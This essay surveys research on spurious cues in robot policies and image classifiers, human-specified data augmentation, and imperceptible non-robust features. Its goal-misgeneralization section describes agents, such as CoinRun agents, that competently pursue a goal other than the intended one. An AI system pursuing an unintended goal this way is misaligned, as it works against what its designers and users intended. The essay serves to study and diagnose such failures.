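# Spurious cues that people cannot perceive or name, and the limits of human-specified augmentation

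## What a spurious cue is and how augmentation removes one

A spurious cue is a feature of a learned system's input that predicts the right answer during training but has no stable connection with the task. In the standard example, a collection of animal photographs shows cows in pastures and camels in deserts. A classifier can score well on these by recognising grass and sand, but may then fail on a camel in a green field. The same thing happens with robots and game-playing agents, whose output is an action.

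An agent's policy is the function that maps its observations to its actions. In imitation learning, engineers record demonstrations and adjust the policy until its actions match the demonstrator's. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Neither method checks which part of the observation a policy used, so a policy that takes the right actions based on the wrong part scores as well as one that uses the right part.

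### Relevant and irrelevant factors

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, split an observation into two groups of factors. The task-relevant factors, u, determine the right action: where the object is, what the instruction asks for. The task-irrelevant factors, v, are everything else, such as the camera's viewpoint or the background. The intended policy chooses its action a from u alone:

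p(a | u, v) = p(a | u)

A policy is invariant to v if, once u is known, learning v does not change which action to expect.

A spurious cue becomes usable when u and v are correlated in the training data. Since u determines the right action, v then predicts it too. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, add that v must also be easier for the network to extract than u. Whether a policy takes the shortcut therefore depends on the network as well as the data.

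Suppose someone records ten demonstrations of a robot arm picking up a red mug on the left of a table, and ten of it picking up a blue mug on the right. The rules "reach for where the mug is" and "reach left for red, right for blue" produce the same twenty actions, so the recordings fit both equally well.

Xing and colleagues measure this kind of correlation in a dataset made of two equally large parts. The parts share no values of u and no values of v, and u and v are independent inside each part. Either factor therefore identifies which part an example came from, which is exactly one bit of information. They divide that bit by the average entropy of the two factors (how much a factor varies, in bits) and get a score of 4 / (C + 4), where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v inside both parts. The score is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other. In the mug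 example, nothing varies inside either half, so C is 0 and the score is 1. If each half had four mug positions and four shades in equal numbers, C would be 8 and the score would be one third.

That supports the advice to collect more varied data, but only up to a point, because you could still tell a mug's side from its shade every time. Overlap removes the cue, with red mugs and blue mugs on both sides.

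The same group created such a correlation in the training data for a real robot arm. They used π0, a vision-language-action model. This is a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model that takes images and an instruction and outputs actions. They fine-tuned π0 on two sets of recordings, each pairing one camera viewpoint with one object and its instruction. When they gave the arm the second set's instruction with the first set's viewpoint, it carried out the first set's task. Its success rate on such mismatched pairings was 0.2.

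Larger datasets do not obviously fix this. Three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of over a million robot recordings from independently collected sub-datasets, were told in simulation to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task that occurs only in a different sub-dataset. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) still describes these models as often relying on spurious correlations.

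### Losing the skill and losing the goal

In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. For example, a robot might skillfully pick up the wrong object, which is a different failure from being unable to pick up anything.

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on computer-generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward, so the reward matched the intended goal. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles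 competently on the way. In training, the relevant factor (the coin's position) had always coincided with an irrelevant one (the end of the level).

The agent's behaviour fitted both "run right" and "run to the wall", so the researchers made the end wall permeable to tell the two apart. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it ran on through, which favours "run right". Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. The network had picked up two cues, neither of which was the coin. Someone who guessed "the wall" from the original videos would have been wrong about the behaviour.

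In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure. A maze version needed more variety. The agent had to find a piece of cheese somewhere within a region in the upper right corner, and it kept using the corner as its guide until that region was quite large, which shows that a cue can mislead an agent even when its correlation with the goal is imperfect.

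Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization when an agent gets low reward but its actions look more like those of an agent pursuing some reward than those of a device with no goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the definition beyond reinforcement learning and require that the system still be capable of the intended goal, meaning that a little more tuning would bring out that capability. Otherwise, they count the failure as one of capability.

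Their main example shows both. An agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they swapped the expert for an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still navigated well, but it followed the anti-expert from penalty to penalty and scored worse than if it had stood still, even though its observations included the rewards.

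A single training regularity can cause a policy to lose capability or to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which the start and the goal never move during training. One policy might memorise the sequence of moves and get stuck from any other starting square. Another might navigate reliably to the square where the goal used to be. An overall success rate does not distinguish these failures, so each needs its own test. A tester can detect lost capability by changing the cue and checking whether the policy can still move skilfully at all. Detecting a wrong goal requires making the cue and the target conflict, then observing which one the policy follows.

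Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, scored SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, separately on grasping the named object and on grasping any object. They trained it to grasp a named object among five, with each object appearing in only three of five regions of the table, and then tested it with the objects in the regions they had held back. Success on the named object fell from 44% to 0%, while the rate of grasping any object fell from 57% to 31%. The model still grasped objects more than half as often as before, but the drop means that it did not fail only at choosing the right object. When objects could lie anywhere on the table, the arm grasped something in only 12% of episodes, so it is hard to call the grasping skill intact in that setting.

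*What Matters, When?* (Chavan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) more cleanly separates choosing an object from moving it. The study trained a smaller imitation policy on 100 demonstrations of a simulated pick-and-place task. In clean scenes the policy succeeded 99.7% of the time. With three decoys of the target's colour on the table, it picked up the right object in only 39.2% of attempts. Its movements remained almost intact. Once it had the right object, it lifted it 93.8% of the time and then placed it 95.5% of the time.

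The distinction also matters for repairs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with a learned model of how the world responds to its actions. Improving this world model should reduce failures of capability. But if the policy's learned representation of what is rewarding is wrong, a better world model can do harm, because the policy plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

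### What recolouring the mug does

Data augmentation means adding altered copies of training examples while keeping the action or label. For the mugs, software could copy each of the twenty recordings and swap the colour in the copy, giving forty recordings, ten for each pairing of a colour with a side. The rule "reach left for red" gives the right action in twenty of the forty, while "reach for where the mug is" gives it in all of them. Because training lowers the error, it moves the policy away from colour and towards position. The network can still use colour, but doing so no longer helps, and if training goes well the policy's action will stay the same when the colour changes.

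Why should an edited picture do the work of a real experiment? Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, give a causal answer. Colour and side go together because of some common cause, perhaps the habits of whoever set up the table. The direct remedy is an intervention: go back to the table and put the blue mug on the left. An edit can stand in for that intervention if it yields the picture that the camera would have taken afterwards. If f is the process that turns the factors of a scene into an image, the requirement in terms of u and v is

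edit(f(u, v)) = f(u, v′)

where v′ is a new, randomly drawn value of the irrelevant factor. An editing tool that smears the mug's handle breaks the requirement by damaging u. One that leaves a faint halo around every recoloured mug adds something that was never in the scene, and Tong and colleagues warn that such artifacts in generated video can introduce new spurious correlations.

When the edit changes the right factor, the gains are large. Chavan and colleagues pasted synthetic decoys into their clean demonstrations and tested the resulting policies among a full mixture of unfamiliar distractors. Success rose from 39.5% to 100% in the task where the receptacle stayed put, and from 14% to 64% where it moved. On the real arm with two viewpoints, Xing and colleagues used an image generator to show each recording from the other camera's position, which raised success on the mismatched pairings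 from 0.2 to 0.55. Recording a third object from both viewpoints gave a success rate of 0.75, so the generated views only partly substituted for new recordings.

A policy that thoroughly ignores v can also still extract u poorly. In the harder of Chavan and colleagues' two tasks, distractors disturbed the internal state of the policy with augmentation alone less than that of any other version compared. Yet after picking up and lifting the object, this policy placed it correctly in only 66.3% of cases. A version with extra guidance about the target was slightly less invariant, but it placed the object correctly in 100% of such cases, and its internal state encoded the receptacle's location more clearly.

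### Cues that stay off the list

In all these repairs, someone already knew what to vary. Xing and colleagues knew that viewpoint was the spurious cue because they had introduced it deliberately. Suppose that the mug recordings had a second flaw, a white tablecloth under every left-hand mug and a cream one under every right-hand mug. Recolouring the mugs would not change the cloths, so the rule "reach left for white cloth" would still give the right action in all forty recordings, and the policy could learn it.

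Ilse and colleagues assume that the edits cover every feature that carries the spurious correlation, and they acknowledge that in real applications there is usually no way to check this. Their procedure chooses edits automatically, but only from a list of ten that people drew up beforehand, including brightness, hue and rotation.

That dependence is central to targeted augmentation. A person identifies the features that are irrelevant to the task, often after seeing the policy fail, and an editing tool varies only those features. The concept space is the set of features that the person can select and the tool can change. A cue can fall outside this space for different reasons.

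A spurious cue may be imperceptible, too faint or too diffuse for a person to see even when looking for it. For example, brightening a photograph by one part in 250 changes almost every pixel value in the file, but nobody comparing prints of the two versions could tell which is which.

A cue may also be visible but unnoticed. If the left-hand mugs were recorded before lunch and the right-hand ones after, the shadows on the table fall in different directions. Anyone could see the shadows, but few people watching a robot pick up mugs would think to mention them. A hint would be enough to get this cue onto the list.

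A cue is unnameable if people have no concept for it, or if the editing tool cannot change it without changing something else. For example, most people can recognise a friend by their walk but would struggle to say what makes it recognisable. Even a cue with a name, such as the gloss on a mug, counts as unnameable if the tool cannot change it without also changing the mug's colour.

These categories overlap, and nobody can categorize a cue before finding it. Xing and colleagues showed that policies trained on Open X-Embodiment use shortcuts, but did not pinpoint which correlations the policies exploit. Does a defence based on a person's list of irrelevant features still work when the policy uses features that are not on the list?

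## Human-specified augmentation, step by step, and where it needs a name

A robot that learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs in a factory may crash when its new owner asks for a glass one. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to explain why a repair needs the owner's help. The engineers cannot know in advance whether glass should matter, because one owner may want the robot to handle all mugs alike, while another may regard the glass object as a cup and not want it at all. The owner knows whether it should matter but may not realise that the glass caused the crash, since the coffee table and the mug's position seem equally likely causes. In this method, software searches for the feature that caused the failure, and the owner decides whether the policy should ignore it.

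### From a failed run to a retrained policy

The procedure starts with a rollout, a single run of the policy. If the owner judges the rollout a failure, they demonstrate the task once in the same scene. The software then has two sequences of actions that start from the same image, s′, and searches for a change to that image that would make the policy act as the owner did.

It does this with a description of the image. A function Φ lists every object i in the scene with the value of each of its concepts j, such as colour or shape. The editing tool changes entries in this list, for example from glass to ceramic, or removes an object altogether. A generative model turns the new list back into an image, ŝ, and the policy runs again from there. Peng and colleagues choose the edit that solves this problem:

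minimise the number of pairs (i, j) for which Φ(ŝ)ᵢⱼ ≠ Φ(s′)ᵢⱼ

subject to |âₜ − aₜ| < ε at every step t

Here aₜ is the owner's action at step t, âₜ is the policy's action when it starts from the edited image, and ε is a small tolerance. The solution is the smallest edit that makes the policy's actions match the demonstration. This test is strict because an edit fails if the policy reaches the mug by a different route.

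Peng and colleagues call the run from the edited scene a counterfactual demonstration, because it shows what the policy would have done if something had been different. The owner watches it alongside the failed run and says whether the mug's material should matter. If it shouldn't, the software copies the owner's demonstration once for each possible material, keeps the actions, and fine-tunes the policy on all the copies. If the material should matter, or if no edit satisfied the constraint, the policy trains on the owner's demonstration alone.

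The method assumes that people can supply the concept space in advance and that an editor can change the concepts in it. Peng and colleagues assume that the space contains some of what affects the policy, but not necessarily all of it. They search it by brute force, which they admit may not be practical. In VIMA, their largest test environment, a simulated arm moves objects that come in 29 shapes and 81 colours. With four objects on the table, there are 432 ways to change one shape or colour and almost 79,000 ways to change two.

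### What the user studies measured

In a pilot, Peng and colleagues asked five people to identify the relevant concepts in five VIMA tasks each, without counterfactuals, and none did better than chance. Two people selected too many concepts. When the task was to put a flower on a pan and only the two shapes mattered, they also selected the colours because they weren't sure what would affect the robot. The other three selected too few. Told to put an object on a blue pan, they selected the goal's colour but not its shape, because it didn't occur to them that the goal could be anything other than a pan. The sample was very small, but the participants made these mistakes even though the features were visible and on a list they already had.

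In the main study, 20 people each judged 12 tasks, giving 240 responses. The tasks came from VIMA and two simpler environments in which an agent travels to a coloured goal. Since training, the researchers had changed an object's colour or shape, added a distracting object, or, in the "other" tasks, changed something outside the concept space, such as the goal's location. Participants tried to identify the cause of the failure, either from the behaviour alone or with a counterfactual based on a demonstration by an ideal demonstrator.

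Counterfactuals made people significantly more accurate in all three environments, and the gain was largest in VIMA, which had the longest list of concepts. It is unclear whether the same people saw both conditions. The paper calls the experiment "between-subject", meaning that different people saw each one, but it describes the counterfactual as following the unaided attempt. If the same people answered twice, some of the gain may come from having a second look.

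The study also tested whether people would reject counterfactuals that changed a feature that mattered. For example, if the instruction was to go to the blue object, a counterfactual with a red object was not a valid substitute. Participants correctly rejected such counterfactuals 79% of the time. Accepting one would have trained the policy to ignore something its owner cared about.

Peng and colleagues then compared four ways of choosing what to augment. One varied all possible concepts at random, two used human feedback, one with counterfactuals and one without, and the last used an oracle that always picked the right concept. More accurate feedback led to more efficient fine-tuning. However, the researchers simulated the two human conditions by augmenting the correct concept as often as participants had identified it in that environment, and a random concept otherwise. They also left the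 "other" tasks out of this comparison, so even the oracle only had to choose from the list.

Every cause in these experiments was visible to people, and all but the "other" changes were in the concept space. The correct answer for the "other" changes was "none", and the researchers had warned participants that the list might be incomplete. These results therefore provide little evidence about how people would cope with a cue that nobody had mentioned.

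Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied that situation with image classifiers. They trained models to rely on a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants saw only its predictions, while others also saw an explanation, such as a map of the pixels that mattered most. The researchers told one group about possible spurious cues but not the other.

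None of the explanations led the uninformed group to conclusively reject the faulty models, and only one method did so in the informed group. That method measures how strongly a model's output depends on a concept that the user supplies, so the user has to name the cue first. With it, the informed group's median recommendation fell to 2, compared with 4 for informed people who saw only predictions. In separate tests, the method struggled to detect the background blur even when the researchers tested for blur specifically. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may reveal unknown cues.

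### A cause that is not on the list

Peng and colleagues did not try their procedure on an imperceptible cue. The following argument uses the procedure's steps to infer what would probably happen, and is not an experimental result.

Suppose the factory recorded mugs on the left with one camera and mugs on the right with another, and each camera leaves a faint, fixed pattern in every image. The policy has learned to choose a side partly from this pattern. The owner's camera happens to leave a pattern like that of the camera used for mugs on the right. Now the owner's mug is on the left, but the arm reaches right, so the owner demonstrates a reach to the left.

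The search may find no edit that works. The software can change the mug's colour, shape and material, but if the pattern stays in place, the arm keeps reaching right. The owner then gets no question to answer, and the policy trains on the single demonstration. That could fix the behaviour in this scene, but it could also teach the policy another shortcut, because the demonstration pairs the new camera's pattern with a reach to the left.

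The search may also return a concept that isn't the main cause. For example, the policy might add up evidence and reach left if the total is positive. The mug's position contributes +2, the camera pattern −3, a red mug +2 and a blue mug 0. With a blue mug the total is −1, so the arm reaches right. Changing the mug to red brings the total to +1, so the arm reaches left as the owner did, and this one edit satisfies the constraint.

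The owner truthfully says that colour shouldn't matter, and the software makes copies in every colour. If training removes the weight on colour and leaves the other weights unchanged, the total becomes −1 for every mug, and the arm now fails even on the red mugs it used to handle correctly. This is a pessimistic case, because fine-tuning on the demonstration would probably change the other weights too. Still, the search shows only that an edit is enough to correct the behaviour, not that the edited feature caused the failure.

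The edit may also work by accident. If the editor redraws the whole image to turn glass into ceramic, it may erase the camera pattern. The arm then reaches left, and the material appears to have been the cause. The software makes copies in other materials, all paired with a reach to the left and none containing the pattern. These copies provide little training signal to change what the policy does when the pattern is present, and the owner's camera will keep producing it.

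If the editor changes only the mug's pixels, the pattern stays in the copies and still predicts the action, just as the tablecloths did when only the mugs changed colour.

Current robot tools combine these two kinds of editing. *Augmentron* (Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues, 2026) generates new surroundings or a new table surface for a recording, then pastes the original pixels of the robot and the task objects on top. This would remove a camera trace from the replaced background but leave any trace in the pasted pixels.

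An editor can also add its own traces, as Tong and colleagues warned about generated video. The risk is particularly clear in Peng and colleagues' procedure, because every edited copy comes from the same demonstration and has the same actions. Any mark the editor leaves therefore predicts those actions perfectly among the copies. Making edited copies of demonstrations with different actions would break this link.

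Augmentation can work even when a cue is faint. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, a single-author preprint that discloses extensive use of AI tools in its theory, experiments and writing, Alavi (2026) planted four cues in pictures of cats and dogs. One was a low-amplitude grating, a faint pattern of stripes. Worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on whichever combination of misleading cues a model handles worst, rose from 0% to 70.9% when exact edits varied all four cues. These edits could remove the grating because Alavi had written the code that added it. A camera pattern is harder to handle because nobody has asked for a tool that varies it.

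An available tool can also fail to make the intended change. In another of Alavi's tests, a text-guided editor was supposed to replace backgrounds, and an automatic check filtered its output. Only 14–43% of the edits that passed the check changed the true background category.

### The odds of a complete list

Peng and colleagues say their approach scales exponentially with the number of visual aspects in a scene, provided the editor can change them once someone has identified them. One demonstration with one object in VIMA could produce 2,349 combinations of shape and colour, but the list of cues may still be incomplete.

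Suppose the training data contain ten spurious cues, and people find each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. On average they find nine. The chance that they find all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To have a 90% chance of finding all ten, they would need to find each one with probability about 0.99.

The independence assumption matters because if a team finds either every cue or none, a 0.9 chance of finding each cue means a 0.9 chance of a complete list. The assumption that every cue has the same chance is optimistic, because a person looking at images has almost no chance of spotting an imperceptible cue. If even one of the ten cues is imperceptible, the chance of a complete list is close to zero, however good people are at finding the other nine.

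The list arguably doesn't need to be complete. A cue does no harm if the policy doesn't use it, or if it keeps predicting the right action after deployment. If only two of the ten cues are in use and liable to change, the chance of finding both is 0.9², or 81%.

Alavi extends this reply with a simple linear model. Each cue has a weight of log(q / (1 − q)), where q is how often it agrees with the right answer in training, and the relevant feature has a weight of the same form. Exact augmentation reduces a cue's weight to zero. The model then answers correctly under every combination of misleading cues, as long as the relevant feature is intact and outweighs all the remaining cues combined.

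Suppose the relevant feature agrees with the right answer 99% of the time, which gives it a weight of 4.6. If each of the ten cues agrees 80% of the time, each weighs 1.39, and the model can tolerate three that nobody found. With the same 0.9 chance of finding each cue, people find at least seven of the ten about 99% of the time. If each cue agrees 95% of the time, it weighs 2.94, and the model can tolerate only one that nobody found. People then have a 74% chance of finding the nine or more cues needed.

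So the 35% figure is too pessimistic if the missed cues are weak. But this calculation assumes a linear model and independent cues, and it doesn't help when the missed cue is strong. It is also hard to know in advance which cues will change. For example, a camera pattern might be harmless for years until someone replaces the camera.

### Removing one cue can expose another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that fixing one problem in an image classifier can make another appear. Each image in their UrbanCars dataset shows a car on a background with another object beside it, and the task is to classify the car as an urban or a country type. In training, the background matches the car type 95% of the time, and so does the extra object, such as a fireplug or a cow.

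A standard classifier scored 97.6% on images with the same mix of cues as in training. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was misleading, 11.2 points when only the extra object was, and 69.2 points when both were. Li and colleagues then tried four methods that use labels to stop a model from relying on a cue. When they supplied labels only for the extra object, the drop from a misleading background grew to between 19.1 and 60.2 points, depending on the method.

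The evidence against targeted augmentation is weaker. On UrbanCars, one such method removed the accuracy drop from the extra object, while the drop from the background grew only from 15.3 to 16.0 points. When both cues were misleading, the drop shrank from 69.2 to 19.4 points, so the method helped overall.

Li and colleagues also tested ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, a good example of an unnoticed cue. Adding a similar watermark to the test images reduced a standard model's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. With background or texture augmentation, the watermark's effect on the carton class grew from 30 to 36 points, but ImageNet's validation set has only 50 cartons, so the difference amounts to three photographs.

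Their own remedy trains a separate final layer for each type of edit and combines the layers according to the kind of change an image seems to contain. It reduced all three drops on UrbanCars to less than 6 points. Someone has to specify the number and types of cues before using it.

Alavi's later tests suggest why a successful repair can lower accuracy. In the mug example, red had helped to outweigh the camera pattern. Removing the influence of colour took that help away, while the weight on the pattern stayed the same. In Alavi's linear model, too, removing a cue can lower accuracy on images where that cue pointed to the right answer, but it never lowers accuracy on the worst combination.

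The same result held for photographs of birds with two planted cues, a background and a watermark. Exact edits to the background reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, though they raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Editing the watermark as well raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

In another experiment, Alavi planted eight cues and used exact edits on four of them. Accuracy on images where only the other cues were misleading fell by an average of 42.4 points. It fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations and improved in none, so learning to ignore some cues did not teach the network to ignore the others. The cues also masked one another in a test that changed one cue at a time and checked whether the prediction flipped. The test found nothing in three of five runs because the remaining cues outweighed the change. The search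 for a small edit that corrects a policy could run into the same problem.

The remaining cues may not always keep the same weight. In *MiMu* (2025), adding watermarks to images with misleading backgrounds made a model rely less on the background. This suggests that cues compete during training, in which case removing one could make the network rely more on another. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that this can happen with unknown cues, and that most evaluations would miss it because they test only the known ones.

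Mistakes about which features are relevant add to the problem. In the bird experiment, Alavi replaced some birds with birds of the other class but kept the original labels. When only the background was covered, these bad edits reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4% when they made up 5% of the training images. Covering both cues made the model more tolerant of them. Participants in the study by Peng and colleagues who failed to reject an unsuitable counterfactual made a related mistake, but about a whole concept at a time.

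### What a person's knowledge adds

When someone does know the cue, a few examples can greatly reduce a classifier's reliance on it. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) tested this on a classifier that had learned to use a known patch in small photographs. Adding the patch changed its prediction for 33.5% of the test images. Fifty relevant counterexamples reduced this to about 10% and raised accuracy on automobiles from 48.3% to 80.5%. They did better than a matched set of 50 examples without the cue in all five repetitions. The repair was incomplete, since adding the patch changed only 1.2% of a clean classifier's predictions.

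Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, explain this efficiency in terms of domains, the separate sources of the data, such as individual cameras or hospitals. With only a few domains, features that differ between them for unrelated reasons will correlate with the answer by chance. Collecting more pictures from the same cameras doesn't solve this, because it adds no new domains. Gao and colleagues show that, in a linear model, a learner does poorly on new domains if it was trained on fewer domains than there are independent ways for them to vary. Targeted augmentation randomises the spurious variations, so the learner needs fewer domains.

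Choosing which features to vary also preserves useful differences between sources. A background can help identify an animal, since wild African elephants don't live in Guatemala. Gao and colleagues therefore pasted animals only onto backgrounds from cameras that had also photographed that species. This raised performance on new cameras from 33.3% to 36.5%. Varying the stain colour on tissue slides raised accuracy in detecting tumours at new hospitals from 75.3% to 90.5%. Randomising everything that differed between sources would have removed useful information along with the spurious cues.

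These examples also show that people can name some technical cues. Pathologists are familiar with stain colour, and Gao and colleagues varied microphone volume settings in a similar way for recordings of birdsong. Changing a named cue can also change others that the person didn't have in mind. Replacing a whole background with one from another camera, for example, also replaces patterns in it that nobody has noticed. The pasted animal keeps its original pixels, so this doesn't remove every trace of the original camera.

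The gains extend to current robot policies. Tandon and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5, a successor to the π0 model, on three tasks, including putting a cup on a saucer and folding a towel. With unfamiliar objects on the table, the policy succeeded 18.0% of the time. Replacing half of the real recordings with edited ones raised this to 45.3% without changing the amount of data. They trained only one policy per task and recipe, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the gain.

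One of their comparison methods applied simple distortions such as noise everywhere except on the robot and the task objects. It reached 52.0% with unfamiliar objects, compared with 66.0% for a larger set of generated scenes. The method requires a list of what to protect, which is usually much shorter than a list of everything that might mislead the policy.

The tests mostly vary things that people can name. Tandon and colleagues changed the objects on the table and its surface, while *RoboAug* (2026) used new backgrounds, distracting objects and lighting. Success on these tests is useful to someone who wants a robot to work in a different kitchen, but it doesn't show whether the policy also relies on cues specific to the camera.

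Preferences are a separate reason to involve people. Peng and colleagues give the example of a robot that has learned to fetch apples and is told to "get the fruit". One owner might want any fruit and another only an apple. Both could have the same kitchen and camera, so the robot could not learn from more images which owner it was working for.

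## Pixel statistics that predict the label and that people cannot see

In the factory example, the robot chose a side partly from a camera pattern that its owner could not see. A network can use such a pattern because it adds up thousands of pixel values, and the total can be a very reliable cue even though each pixel may carry almost no information.

### Adding up faint evidence

A hypothetical dataset contains greyscale pictures of mugs, each 64 by 64 pixels, with brightness levels from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A fixed pattern makes half of the pixels 1 level brighter and the other half 1 level darker in every picture with the mug on the left, and in none with the mug on the right. For simplicity, the rest of each picture is plain grey with random noise that is independent from pixel to pixel and has a standard deviation of 10 levels. Someone who knew the pattern but could check only one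 pixel would guess the mug's side correctly about 52% of the time.

Now multiply each pixel by +1 where the pattern is brighter and by −1 where it is darker, and add up the results. The plain grey cancels out. If the pattern is present, all 4,096 pixels push the total the same way, so it averages 4,096. If the pattern is absent, the total averages 0. The noise partly cancels, leaving a standard deviation of 10 × √4,096 = 640. The signal is therefore 6.4 times the noise. In general, for a pattern of a levels spread over n pixels, with noise of standard deviation σ:

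signal / noise = a√n / σ

A cut-off halfway between the two averages would misclassify about one picture in 1,500. A person doing this by eye would have to remember 4,096 signs and add or subtract each pixel's value according to its sign. A network can do this routinely, because even the simplest classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs.

The network also has to find the pattern, but that doesn't take much data. Subtracting the average of 200 pictures of right-hand mugs from the average of 200 pictures of left-hand mugs gives the pattern plus errors of about 1 level per pixel, as large as the pattern itself. This rough copy, used as weights, still gives a signal 4.5 times the noise, enough to classify about 99% of new pictures correctly.

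This makes the pattern hard to remove by editing objects. If the mug fills a quarter of the picture and recolouring it removes the pattern there, 3,072 pixels remain and the signal is still 5.5 times the noise. Shifting the whole picture by one pixel weakens the signal far more. If the pattern is random, its signs then match the weights only about half the time, and the signal almost vanishes. Random cropping, a routine augmentation that shifts pictures, could therefore make this cue much harder to use, even though nobody chose it with the cue in mind.

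Neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to vary together, unlike those in a grey image with independent noise. Suppose all the pixels in each block of 8 by 8 fluctuate as one. If the pattern is also constant within each block, there are only 64 independent measurements and the signal falls to 0.8 times the noise. If the pattern alternates evenly within each block, the shared fluctuations cancel and the pattern becomes easier to detect. So a faint pattern can be easy to detect in smooth photographs if it is fine.

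*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) analyses a more general version of this problem. Its model has two classes of images with averages +μ and −μ and a covariance matrix Σ (a table of how much each pixel varies and how pixels vary together). The best classifier takes the sign of a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights Σ⁻¹μ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight of anything that varies a lot from image to image. For example, if left-hand pictures were 20 levels brighter on average but overall brightness varied by 40 levels between pictures, the signal would be only half the noise. That difference would be easy to see in the averages but much less useful than the faint pattern.

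### Useful features that look like noise

Ilyas and colleagues argue that ordinary image collections contain many predictive features that mean nothing to people. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. If the two classes have labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful when it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

Here E is the average over the data. A feature is robust if it remains useful after someone makes the worst possible small change, δ, to every image:

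E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. The mug pattern is an example, because reversing its change of 1 level at every pixel gives a left-hand picture the total of a right-hand one, and a person would not notice the difference.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed to make a classifier go wrong. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that many of these perturbations alter features that predict the label, whereas the usual view was that they exploit a flaw in the network. They built a training set to test this proposal.

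The researchers started with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and ships. For each training picture, they chose one of the ten classes at random and computed a tiny change that made a standard classifier assign the picture to that class. They then labelled the altered picture with that class. A photograph of a dog might become an almost identical photograph labelled "ship". To a person, most of the resulting collection looks mislabelled.

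A new network trained only on these pictures reached 63.3% accuracy on normal, correctly labelled test pictures. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. The tiny changes must therefore have contained information that a classifier can use to recognize real ships and dogs.

Some of this accuracy could have come from visible features, since a perturbation might make a dog look very slightly more like a ship even to a person. A second version of the training set controls for this by giving every image in a class the same wrong label, so that all the dogs might be labelled as ships. A network that learned the visible features would then call real dogs ships and do badly on the normal test. The network trained on this set still reached 43.7% accuracy. On a version of ImageNet with nine animal classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with consistent wrong labels,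 compared with 96.6% for normal training.

The second result matters more here because the visible features also predicted the labels in training. The network could have relied on them alone, but it learned the invisible ones as well. The invisible features also don't seem to be specific to one network. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on such pictures, and the designs that learned most from them were also the ones that, after normal training, were most often fooled by perturbations computed for the original network.

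These features may not be spurious cues. They predicted the labels of new test pictures, but those pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures. This test can't distinguish a feature that depends on how someone assembled the collection from a subtle texture that ships have everywhere. The experiment shows that networks learn predictive features that people can't see, but not how many of those features would fail to predict labels in other collections.

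### Artifacts, fragments and bugs

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a feature can help a classifier without being informative in any wider sense. They extracted robust and non-robust features from image collections and trained networks on each kind, using one method with labels and three without. In the three methods without labels, networks learned to match altered copies of the same picture, fill in missing patches or remove added noise. They then used a linear classifier to test how useful the resulting representations were, compared with those learned from normal pictures by the same method.

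On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of the normal accuracy under every learning method, while non-robust features fell to 31% under the worst one. On Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust features kept 65% of the normal accuracy when the network trained with labels but only 14% when it learned by removing noise. The paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

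That conclusion is a reasonable objection to calling the features "real", although the test was somewhat biased towards it. The features came from a classifier trained with labels, so they were likely to suit training with labels best. The conclusion also offers little reassurance when training a robot by imitation, because the demonstrator's actions are the labels, and a cue that is useless for filling in missing patches can still make an arm reach the wrong way.

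Alternatively, the features may look meaningless only because people see them out of context. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They call these features entangled with the robust ones.

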